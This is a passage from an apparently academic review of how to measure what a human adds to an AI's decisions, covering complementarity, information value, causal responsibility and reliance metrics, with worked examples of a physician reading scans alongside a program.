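where *w* is the weight on the human's judgment and may differ from type to type.

Suppose that the AI has the lower loss overall. Subtracting its loss from both sides and averaging over all cases gives

team's loss − AI's loss = (average *w*) × (average gap) + covariance of *w* and the gap,

where the gap is the human's loss minus the AI's. The first term on the right can't be negative, since the AI is better on average. The team can therefore beat the AI only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, meaning that the team gives the human more weight on the types where she does relatively well.

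Complementarity is therefore impossible in several cases. If *w* never varies, the covariance is zero. If neither member's loss varies from type to type, the gap is constant and the covariance is again zero. If one member is at least as good as the other on every type, no weighted average of the two can beat that member.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate the condition with doctors who grade the severity of a disease. The two types of case are equally common, and the doctor's judgment gets a weight of 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Each loss is an average error in grades:

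| | Doctor, types 1 and 2 | AI, types 1 and 2 | Team, types 1 and 2 | Averages (doctor, AI, team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.53 |
| Different strengths | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.45 |

The doctor's average, the AI's average and the weights are the same in both rows, but the team beats the AI only in the second row, where the members' strengths differ enough. If the weights in the first row were 0.9 and 0.1, so that the team relied on the wrong member each time, its loss would be 0.79, worse than either member's. Both members may also do worse on the same cases. In another example from the paper, both have a higher loss on type 1, and the team still reaches 0.45 because the doctor's loss varies much more than the AI's.

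In this model, a complementary team always leaves at least one type of case with no gain over the doctor alone, and that type may do worse. The team's loss on each type lies between the doctor's and the AI's, so a team that did better than the doctor on every type could not do better than the AI on any, and would not be complementary. In the second row, the loss for patients of type 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. If the types correspond to groups of people, a better average may come at the expense of one group.

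Hemmer and colleagues name two sources of such differences in strength. With information asymmetry, one member knows something that the other doesn't, as when a physician has spoken to the patient. With capability asymmetry, one member makes better use of what both can see, as when a program detects a pattern in a scan that the physician overlooks. Giving the program the physician's notes may shrink her information advantage, but she may still interpret them better than the program does. Ferrario and colleagues object that the underlying account is very general and doesn't explain how the members compare and reconcile their answers.

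### Knowing whom to follow

A team can do worse than its least accurate member even when every member is calibrated. A member is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions and fixed rules that turn the members' probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident member. The only rules that never do worse than the least accurate member, whatever the cases are like, always follow the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

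They prove this by building cases that defeat any other rule. Following their recipe for the averaging rule gives 64 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Physician's probability of a fracture | AI's probability of a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Fracture | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | No fracture | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Fracture | 100% | 40% |
| 27 | Fracture | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | No fracture | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Fracture | 40% | 100% |

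Both members are perfectly calibrated. The physician, for example, gives a 90% chance of a fracture on 30 scans, 27 of which show one, and a 40% chance on five, two of which do. Each member alone makes five errors and is right on 59 scans. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% on all six scans without a fracture, so the team wrongly calls all six fractures and is right on only 58 scans. Following the more confident member produces the same six errors.

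The recipe is to find a set of probabilities at which the rule goes against one member, then build cases in which that member is right. Repeating this for each member and pooling the cases gives a set on which the rule does worse than every member.

Teams can still beat their members under the theorem. A physician who had learned from earlier scans that there is no fracture when one member gives 90% and the other 40% would get all 64 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either independent predictions or knowledge of how the two members' predictions, taken together, relate to the outcomes. Since nobody can assume that a person's and an AI's predictions are independent, they favour learning from joint records of predictions and outcomes. Their exception for certainty also suggests a modest division of labour, in which one member decides and the other overrules only obvious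 mistakes. The theorem covers accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If predictions are scored by squared error instead, averaging the two probabilities is never worse than the worse member.

In the first hospital, the physician and the program disagree on 250 scans, and the program is right on 150 of these, or 60%. To add anything, she has to choose correctly in more than 60% of the disagreements, because she could reach 60% by always accepting the program's answer. She ends up with the right answer on 120 + 70 = 190, or 76%.

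*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a theory of when a team can do better than each member alone. It assumes that each member derives an answer and a confidence level from a noisy, normally distributed signal, and that the team decides from these alone. Whether the team can succeed then depends on the correlation between the members' errors and on metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. In this model, as errors become more correlated, neither member has much to go on in a growing share of the disagreements. Above some threshold of correlation, choosing between the two answers is no better than always following the better member.

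The general point about correlation doesn't depend on their model. In the first hospital, the correlation between the members' errors is about 0.14. If the physician also got wrong every case the program got wrong, the correlation would be about 0.84 and oracle selection would score 85%, no better than the program alone.

Their formula for the threshold is less useful. For two members with the same accuracy *a*, it reduces to *a*² / (1 − *a*), which is 0.5 when both are guessing and 3.2 when both are 80% accurate, although no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only near chance. They also write that two members with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8 and that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, but neither statement agrees with the formula. For the physician and her program, the formula gives about 3.15, so it offers no usable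 cut-off.

The model's predictions of team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed accuracy across 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models. This suggests that the model can rank pairs by how well they will do together, but the correlation doesn't confirm the threshold formula.

Campagner and colleagues also see good overriding as a sign of metacognitive sensitivity, but warn that it depends partly on how the interaction is organised. Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which a person and an AI arrive at an answer that neither had before, too. A gain of that kind is synergy in the strict sense, and some of the clinical studies show a little of it. In the colorectal study, people reached the right answer in 245 cases where both their own first answer and the AI's had been wrong, but they also abandoned a shared right answer in 173 cases.

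### Complementarity as a yes-or-no property

Whether a team counts as complementary depends on the benchmark. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes comparing the team with the better of its members' answers on each case (oracle selection), instead of with the member who is better on average. A team that selects one of its members' answers can't beat this benchmark, because the selected answer is never better than the better of the two. Averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions can't beat it either, because the truth is 0 or 1 and one member's probability is always at least as close to it as the average. Averaging estimates of a quantity can beat it. If a physician estimates a tumour at 18 mm, the program estimates 22 mm and the true size is 20 mm, the average is more accurate than either estimate.

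Ferrario thinks this benchmark suits high-stakes work, where errors on particular cases matter. It is a good test for synergy but a poor measure of the human contribution, because a physician who always knew when to overrule her program would only match the benchmark, even though she raised the program's score from 85% to 95%.

Ferrario and colleagues object more broadly to the usual definition, which assigns a team the value 1 if its loss on a particular dataset is lower than that of either member, and 0 otherwise. A team that beats its better member by one case in 1,000 therefore gets the same value as a team that halves the errors. Two very poor members can also get a 1 if they do slightly better together. The value is known only once the true answers are known, so it can't help a physician decide about her current patient. It may no longer hold after the program is updated or the physician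 has learned more. It also doesn't account for the resources used to achieve the gain.

Ferrario and colleagues base their solution on computational reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of science. It holds that people are justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate results for the task. They treat the person, the AI and their way of working together as one such process. Past complementarity is evidence that this process is reliable, and the evidence is stronger if the gains were large, stable and took few resources to achieve. Other evidence includes whether the task and its labels make sense by the standards of the field, and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors errors. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then optimise for the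 yes-or-no result and neglect everything else that bears on reliability.

They also replace the yes-or-no value with a quantity,

net gain = (better member's loss − team's loss) − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. In the first hospital the team makes 40 fewer errors than the program alone. Suppose that the physician spends two minutes on each scan, or 2,000 minutes in all, and that the hospital wants at least one error avoided per hour of her time. The cost is then equivalent to about 33 errors, and the net gain is about 7. If the hospital demanded one error avoided every 40 minutes, the cost would be equivalent to 50 errors and the net gain would be −10. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want institutions to report and justify their λ. They describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a program.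 She improves on its results only slightly, and every extra check takes up scarce time and has to stand up in court, so her laboratory may reasonably decide not to pursue the gain.

The repair deals well with the size and cost of a gain. The reliability of the whole process is also a better guide than a single comparison for a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. But reliability doesn't measure what the physician added, since the program alone can make a process reliable. Measuring her part still requires *T* − *A*. The yes-or-no objection doesn't apply to this difference, because it is a number that can carry a margin of error. The other objections do, because it too applies to a particular set of cases, depends on their labels and becomes known only afterwards.

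The net gain can serve the same purpose if it is applied to all teams. Ferrario and colleagues define it only for teams that have already achieved complementarity, which excludes every team in which the person did harm. The formula works just as well without that restriction. For the hotel reviews, it gives a loss of 4 points before any cost is subtracted.

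## Measuring the information and the influence that the human adds

A physician can know something that her AI program doesn't and still lower its score, because she overrules it at the wrong moments. *T* − *A* is then negative, and a hospital that looked only at this difference might remove her when it should have trained her. Information measures estimate what a person knows that the AI doesn't, and influence measures estimate how far the person determined the decision. A person can score high on either and zero on the other, so the two shouldn't be confused.

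### What an ideal decision maker could learn from the human

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) value information by how much someone could gain from it. They imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how often every combination of signals and outcomes occurs and always picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. A signal can be a test result, an AI's prediction or another person's decision.

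Their example is whether to take an umbrella. Going without one in the rain costs 100 points, and carrying one on a dry day costs 50. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days. With no other information, the ideal decision maker never takes the umbrella and loses 30 points a day on average, since always taking it would lose 35. Now suppose that half of all mornings are cloudy and that rain falls only on those days, so that 60% of cloudy days turn wet. Taking the umbrella on cloudy days loses 50 points on the 40% of them that stay dry, or 10 points a day over the whole year. Knowing about the clouds is therefore worth 20 points a day. If *R*(*V*) is the expected payoff with signal *V* and *R*(∅) the payoff with no signal, then

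information value of *V* = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

A signal may be worth less to someone who already has other information. Guo and colleagues therefore define the agent-complementary information value (ACIV), which is the value of *V* on top of the decisions *D* that some person or AI already makes:

ACIV(*V*; *D*) = *R*(*D* and *V* together) − *R*(*D*).

If a person takes her umbrella on every cloudy day and on no other day, anyone who sees whether she takes it can tell whether it is cloudy, and seeing the clouds as well gives them no more information.

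Guo and colleagues mostly ask what an AI could add to people's decisions, but they note that the formula also works in reverse. To measure the human's information, *D* has to be the AI's predictions and *V* the person's decisions. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper by Guo, Hartline and colleagues, defines the same quantity. To estimate it from data, researchers train one model to predict the outcome from the AI's predictions alone and another to predict it from those predictions and the person's decisions. They then choose the best decision under each model for every case and average the difference in payoff. They should test both models on cases not used in training, because a model that has memorised its training data makes a signal look more valuable than it is.

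### What a yes or no leaves out

In the first hospital from the scan example, one can do this by counting. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, half of the scans show a fracture, and scans with and without a fracture follow the same pattern.

| What the ideal decision maker sees | Best policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answer | Follow the program | 850 |
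| The program's answer and the physician's first answer | Follow the program | 850 |
| The program's answer and the physician's final answer | Follow the physician | 890 |

Adding the physician's first answers to the program's does not improve decisions, even though she is right on 100 scans that the program gets wrong. The program is right in 150 of their 250 disagreements, so for someone who sees only that they disagree, the best choice is always to side with the program.

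Her final answers are worth 4 points, because they also show in which disagreements she keeps her own answer. She is right on 70 of those 100 scans, so it is better to follow her on them.

A yes or no doesn't record how sure she was. She may have answered "fracture" for two scans, having seen a clear fracture line on one and nearly guessed on the other. If she had marked her first answers as sure or unsure, and had later stuck to exactly the sure ones, the ideal decision maker could have gained the same 4 points from the answers she gave before seeing the program's output. A study that records only a yes or no before the advice can therefore find that the human adds no information when she adds a lot. Asking for a probability instead would take little extra effort.

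The zero also depends on the payoff. If the payoff is accuracy, a signal has value only when it changes a decision, and her first answers never do. They do change how confident we should be in the program, which is right on 93% of the scans where she agrees with it and 60% of those where she doesn't. The Brier score reflects this because it penalises the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. With a payoff of 1 minus that penalty, her first answers are worth about 0.021 and her final answers about 0.034. Her first answers would also be useful to a hospital that could send the 250 disputed scans to a second reader.

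Final answers have a different weakness, because she gives them after seeing the program's answers. If the program also displayed its confidence, and she overruled it mainly when its confidence was low, part of the 4 points would come from the program's own information. Evaluators can avoid this by including in *D* everything the program displayed.

### Testing for knowledge that the data lack

An expert often can't list what she notices. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether she notices anything useful beyond the recorded data. The null hypothesis is that her decisions are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same recorded data.

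The test pairs cases whose records are as similar as possible. Suppose a physician sees two patients with nearly identical records, admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted needed a hospital bed. Swapping her two decisions would make both wrong. If she relied only on the records, a swap would be as likely to make her decisions more accurate as less accurate. The researchers therefore swap the decisions within each pair at random, repeat this many times and count how often the swapped decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert probably used something that the records don't contain.

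Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians at a large academic hospital system who were deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The recorded data were the nine inputs to a standard risk score. The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information that the score lacked. Comparing only the accuracy of the physicians and the score might have made the physicians look unnecessary.

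The result doesn't show how much the physicians' information was worth or whether they would use it well alongside the score. The test can also mislead if the paired records are not similar enough, since a physician who responds to a small recorded difference may seem to know something that isn't in the records. Guo and colleagues' method does measure how much the information is worth. They compared radiologists' written reports with five image models on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa.

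### When the AI repeats what the human knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from everything the person knows, and not from the decisions that she makes. They write *v*(*S*) for the amount by which a signal *S* could reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. With *H* now standing for the human's information and *A* for the AI's output, the marginal value of the AI's information is

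*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

This is the same idea as ACIV without the trouble over yes-or-no answers, although in practice nobody can observe all that a physician knows.

To show how overlap affects the value, they imagine that the world contains many equally informative clues about some quantity, such as the size of a tumour. The person sees some of the clues and the AI sees others, and each reports the average of what they have. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the two reports, which grow in proportion to the number of clues, then the AI's report adds the precision

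(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

Suppose a physician has ten clues and prior knowledge is worth one more. She could work with either of two programs. The errors below are expected squared errors.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clues the program has | 4 | 10 |
| Clues it shares with the physician | 0 | 8 |
| Error of the program alone | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| Error of the physician alone | 0.091 | 0.091 |
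| Error of the two, ideally combined | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| What the program adds to the physician | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| What the physician adds to the program | 0.133 | 0.008 |

Program 2 is far more accurate alone but adds only a third as much, because it mostly repeats what she already knows. Its two new clues are worth only about 1.1, since she sees them averaged with eight old ones and can't pick them out.

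The last row shows the human contribution. The physician adds 16 times as much to Program 1 as to Program 2, although she has the same ten clues in both columns. Information value therefore depends on both the physician and the program, so a hospital that replaces its program has to measure it again.

Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided that it keeps drawing clues at random from the same accessible pool. The human contribution can still shrink. Even if the physician continues to have the same share of the AI's clues, the AI gains more and more of hers, until she can add only those that it can't access, such as how a patient winces when she presses his knee.

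Two signals can also be worth more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their evidence is independent. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither flag has any value without the other. The 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues gives a purer case, in which the outcome depends only on whether two random bits differ, so it can be predicted from both bits together but not from either alone. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, tries to separate such joint information from the information each member has alone.

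### Good information, badly used

An ideal decision maker can always ignore a signal, so information value can't be negative and can't reveal harm. Amin and colleagues supply the missing piece for the AI's side. They show that the improvement from giving a person AI advice equals the marginal value of the advice minus a penalty for using it badly. With the roles swapped, and assuming that the AI alone makes the best use of its own information, the same bookkeeping gives

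*T* − *A* = value of the human's extra information − loss from combining it badly,

where *T* and *A* are again the scores of the team and of the AI alone. The people who judged hotel reviews lowered the AI's accuracy by 4 points. They may have known nothing that it didn't and overruled it for no good reason, or they may have had information worth 5 points and lost 9 by misusing it. Better training or a better interface would help only in the second case.

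One way to lose information is correlation neglect, the double-counting of shared evidence. Suppose a program has 20 clues, including all ten of the physician's. She has nothing to add, so an ideal combination would leave the program's error at 0.048. If she treats her ten clues as new evidence and counts them twice, the error rises to 0.053.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if people keep double-counting like this, AI alone must eventually become the best option. This holds only for an AI that can become more precise than the human, because in their model AI alone cannot be the best option before then. A program with access to fewer clues than the physician never becomes that precise, however well it uses them.

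People seldom know how their errors are related to the AI's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some strategies guarantee an improvement even for someone unsure how good the information is. The correlation at the first hospital is about 0.14, so it doesn't meet that condition.

In practice, people can lose much of the information that an AI gives them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They compared the value of the information in the AI's predictions and in each set of judgments with the most that anyone could have gained from all the recorded information. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of that maximum, and the participants' unaided judgments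 about 15%. After participants saw the predictions, their judgments contained about 30%, less than half of what the predictions contained.

The measure has a moral gap because it counts any signal that helps to predict the outcome as information, including signals that a court or an employer would have to disregard. In the same data, one of the signals that people used more than the AI did was whether the video showed someone with dark skin.

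Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One model used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants, so its predictions added about 75% more information to the participants' own guesses than the other model's did. That model reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other reduced them by 6.0, a difference within the margin of error. When the interface highlighted the features on which the model could add information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The extra information therefore limits how much a team can gain, and people may need help to approach that limit.

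### How far the human determined the decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to quantify a person's contribution to what an automated system does. Their main example is a weapon that identifies possible targets while a person decides whether to attack. They divide the task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, any of which the person or the automation may do. They then ask how much of the variation in the final action the automation accounts for.

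They measure variation by entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a yes-or-no decision *Z* is "yes" with probability *p*, its entropy is

H(*Z*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The conditional entropy H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains, on average, once one knows the automation's output *Y*. The total uncertainty then has two parts,

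H(*Z*) = I(*Z*; *Y*) + H(*Z* | *Y*),

where the mutual information I(*Z*; *Y*) is the part that the output accounts for. Douer and Meyer attribute the rest to the human. Dividing it by the total gives the person's causal responsibility:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

It is 0 when the automation's output settles the decision and 1 when the decision is statistically independent of that output.

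In the first hospital, half of the final answers are "fracture", so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. The physician overrides the program's answer on 10% of scans, whichever answer it gives, so H(*Z* | *Y*) is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Her causal responsibility is therefore about 0.47. It is nearly half, though she changes only one answer in ten, because entropy rises steeply as soon as a decision stops being fully predictable.

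Douer and Meyer calculated the measure for an ideally rational operator of the weapon. They describe the abilities of the operator and the automation by their sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between average readings for targets and for other objects. When the automation's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than triple, responsibility is close to zero. When the two sensitivities are equal, responsibility is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, since poor advice gives the operator little reason to change her mind.

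Differences in goals can affect the human's responsibility more than differences in ability. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the human, the human's responsibility was under 10% if both set a similar threshold for attacking. It rose to 40–50% if their thresholds differed more than tenfold, because a rational operator relies less on advice that serves other priorities. Whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it made no difference, because she had the same information either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much effect.

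These calculations need strong assumptions. The people, the automation and their surroundings must not change over time, so the measure doesn't suit someone who is still learning or getting tired. The record must also be long enough to represent all three. For the weapon, Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator is rational, that she knows how good the automation is and that her errors are independent of the automation's. The model contains no noise within the system, so everything the automation's output doesn't explain counts as the human's contribution.

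### Influence without merit

That last assumption is a problem with real people, because lapses of attention also make their decisions less predictable. The table compares the physician with four other people who could work with the same program on the same 1,000 scans.

| Person | Overrides, right and wrong | Final accuracy | *T* − *A* (points) | Information value of final answers (points) | Causal responsibility |
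|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 70 and 30 | 89% | +4 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Reverses 10% of the program's answers at random | 15 and 85 | 78% | −7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Accepts every answer | None | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the program and keeps the physician's first answers | 100 and 150 | 80% | −5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reverses every answer | 150 and 850 | 15% | −70 | 0 | 0 |

The physician and the person who reverses answers at random have the same causal responsibility, although the physician raises the program's accuracy by 4 points and the other person lowers it by 7. The calculation doesn't use the true diagnosis, so it can't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Someone who overruled the program on 100 scans, spread evenly over its two answers, would have a causal responsibility of 0.47 whether accuracy rose to 95% or fell to 75%.

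The last two rows show that the formula is an imperfect measure even of influence. Someone who reverses every one of the program's answers changes all 1,000 decisions but scores 0, because her answers are fully predictable from the program's. Someone who ignores the program scores 0.81 when she should score 1. Her answers match the program's on 750 scans only because both are often right, but the formula attributes the match to the automation. To separate agreement from influence, researchers need to run an experiment that shows the AI's output in some cases and hides it in others, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with bail hearings.

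Influence and merit go together for the ideal operator in the weapon example if she and the automation have the same goals, because she overrules it only when that improves the expected result. Her responsibility is therefore a useful benchmark for how much influence a person should have, and a real person can have too much or too little.

Influence measures for generated text have the same limitation. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution as the mutual information between a person's input and the text, divided by the text's total information. If a text contains 1,000 bits of information for someone who hasn't seen the prompt and 600 for someone who has, the human contribution is 40%. A prompt full of detailed falsehoods could score as high as an accurate one.

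### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors. In each trial, they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

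The researchers made the two kinds of rectangle easy to tell apart for half of the students (a sensitivity of 2.3) and hard for the other half (1.0). Every student worked with a good classifier (also 2.3) and a poor one (1.0) for 100 trials each. The first 50 were mainly for practice. Afterwards, the students rated their part in the decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student, classifier | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1–7) | Sensitivity of classifier alone | Sensitivity of team |
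|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Poor, good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Good, poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Good, good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The prediction fails badly in the second row. Students who could hardly tell the rectangles apart should have relied almost entirely on the good classifier, but their influence was nearly four times the ideal. They would have done better to copy the light, since their team's sensitivity was 2.0 and the classifier's was 2.3. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overrating their own ability.

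More influence didn't mean a larger contribution in the other rows either. Poor students with the poor classifier had more influence (77%) than good students with the good classifier (60%), but they raised their classifier's sensitivity by only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the good students.

A second experiment gave 30 students the hard version of the task and two good classifiers. One weighted errors as the students did. The other was biased so strongly toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of intact items. Measured responsibility was 43% with the first classifier, where the model predicted 12%, and 85% with the second, where it predicted 73%. Both experiments therefore found responsibility well above the prediction in the first case.

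Across the six conditions, predicted and measured responsibility correlated at 0.98. The model evidently ranks conditions well, but a correlation ignores errors in level, and the model made a large one when it predicted 12% where people showed 43–46%. Measured and felt responsibility correlated at 0.94, so students had a fair idea of when they contributed more. However, their ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much influence they actually had. Most were engineering students, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. A physician who learns of her mistakes months later, or never, may judge her own contribution less accurately.

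### Judging a single decision

Causal responsibility is an average over many decisions, which makes it a poor guide to blame for one of them. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied it to an Israeli dairy, where an alert signals that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About 99.975% of alerts are true, while the operators estimate that they judge a tank's state correctly 90% of the time. Even when the operator believes the tank holds milk, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Cleaning a tank that still holds milk ruins the milk and costs 5,040 shekels on average, while a needless inspection costs 750. The best policy is therefore always to follow the alert, and under that policy the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

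Douer and colleagues described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator in the group thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all rated that responsibility at or near the maximum. The researchers compare this to a known tendency to blame the person and overlook the situation, though they call the five answers anecdotal.

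The four may have had a point, because in the story the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The calculation reduces what the staff know to a yes or no that is right 90% of the time, just as the physician's first answers reduced what she had seen on the scans. The operator could have called the supervisor and learned when the tank was filled, which is much stronger evidence than that yes or no.

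*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for single events, one of influence and one of merit. The influence measure compares the probabilities that follow from the human's evidence alone, from the system's evidence alone and from both combined. The human's share is 0 if the combined probabilities equal the system's, 1 if they equal the human's, and one half if both sources point to the same probabilities. The measure assumes that the human combined the evidence rationally, since nobody can observe the probabilities in her head.

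The other measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time and not how things turned out. If *U* is the expected utility of the chosen action and *U** that of the best one available, the rating is

e^(*U* − *U**),

which is 1 for the best action and approaches 0 as the action gets worse. The rating depends on the unit of utility. An operator who doubts an alert and goes to inspect the tank expects to lose about 737 shekels more than one who starts cleaning at once. If utility is in shekels, the rating is practically zero, and if it is in thousands of shekels, the same inspection gets 0.48. Anyone who wants to use the rating in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the unit.

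## Laboratory experiments in which people receive AI advice

To find out what people would have decided without an AI's advice, researchers usually ask them to answer each question twice, before and after seeing the advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions. Participants first read a short passage and chose one of four answers by themselves. They then saw the question again with an AI's advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice correct on four of every six questions.

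*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the design of these experiments to older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" decides after hearing from an "advisor". Experiments with an AI as the advisor became much more common around 2020. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. In 20 of them, people answered before they saw the advice.

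### Measures of reliance

The physician in the first hospital from the scan example also answers twice, so her answers are enough to calculate four common measures:

| Measure | Calculation | First hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / cases where the first answers differ | 150 / 250 = 0.60 |
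| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer / cases where only the AI is right at first | 120 / 150 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the person keeps / cases where only the human is right at first | 70 / 100 = 0.70 |

The agreement fraction is a poor measure of reliance because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway, such as the 750 scans on which the physician and the program agreed from the start. The switch fraction leaves out those scans, but it doesn't account for whether the advice was right. If she had switched in a random 60% of the disagreements, both fractions would be the same, but she would have been right on only 83% of the scans, fewer than the program alone.

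Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the other two ratios to separate good uses of advice from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is how often people accept advice that would correct them, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements scores 0.60 and 0.40, below the physician's 0.80 and 0.70. Both ratios exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

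*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with advice from a language model, also combines the two into one number, the rate at which people switch to right advice divided by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. The physician's ratio is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, while the ratio for anyone who switches at random is 1.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers use the weight of advice,

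weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a physician first estimates a tumour at 18 mm, the program estimates 22 mm and she settles on 21 mm, she has moved 3 of the 4 mm towards the program's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if she kept her first estimate and 1 if she adopted the program's. Like the switch fraction, the weight measures how much the advice influenced her, not whether it made her more accurate, since it is 0.75 whether the tumour turns out to measure 18 mm or 22 mm.

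The definitions of "over-reliance" that Raees and Papangelis collect give very different figures for the same behaviour. The program is wrong on 150 scans, and the physician's final answer is also wrong on 80 of these, or 53%. But on 50 of those 80, she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. She was right at first on the other 100 scans, and switched to the program's wrong answer on 30 of them, or 30%. Some researchers divide those 30 by all 250 disagreements and get 12%.

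### Self-reliance and the human contribution

Of these measures, relative self-reliance comes closest to giving the human credit, because it covers the cases in which the person knew better than the AI and asks whether she acted on it. Let *h* be the share of cases that only the human gets right at first and *a* the share that only the AI gets right. If people keep the answers they share with the AI, then

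*T* − *A* = self-reliance × *h* − (1 − AI reliance) × *a*,

where *T* and *A* are the scores of the team and of the AI alone. For the physician, this is 0.70 × 10 − 0.20 × 15, or 7 − 3 = 4 points. Everything she adds to the program's score is in the self-reliance term.

The ratio still can't replace the difference. Someone who never changes her mind has a perfect self-reliance of 1 but an AI reliance of 0, and she would lower the program's score by 5 points.

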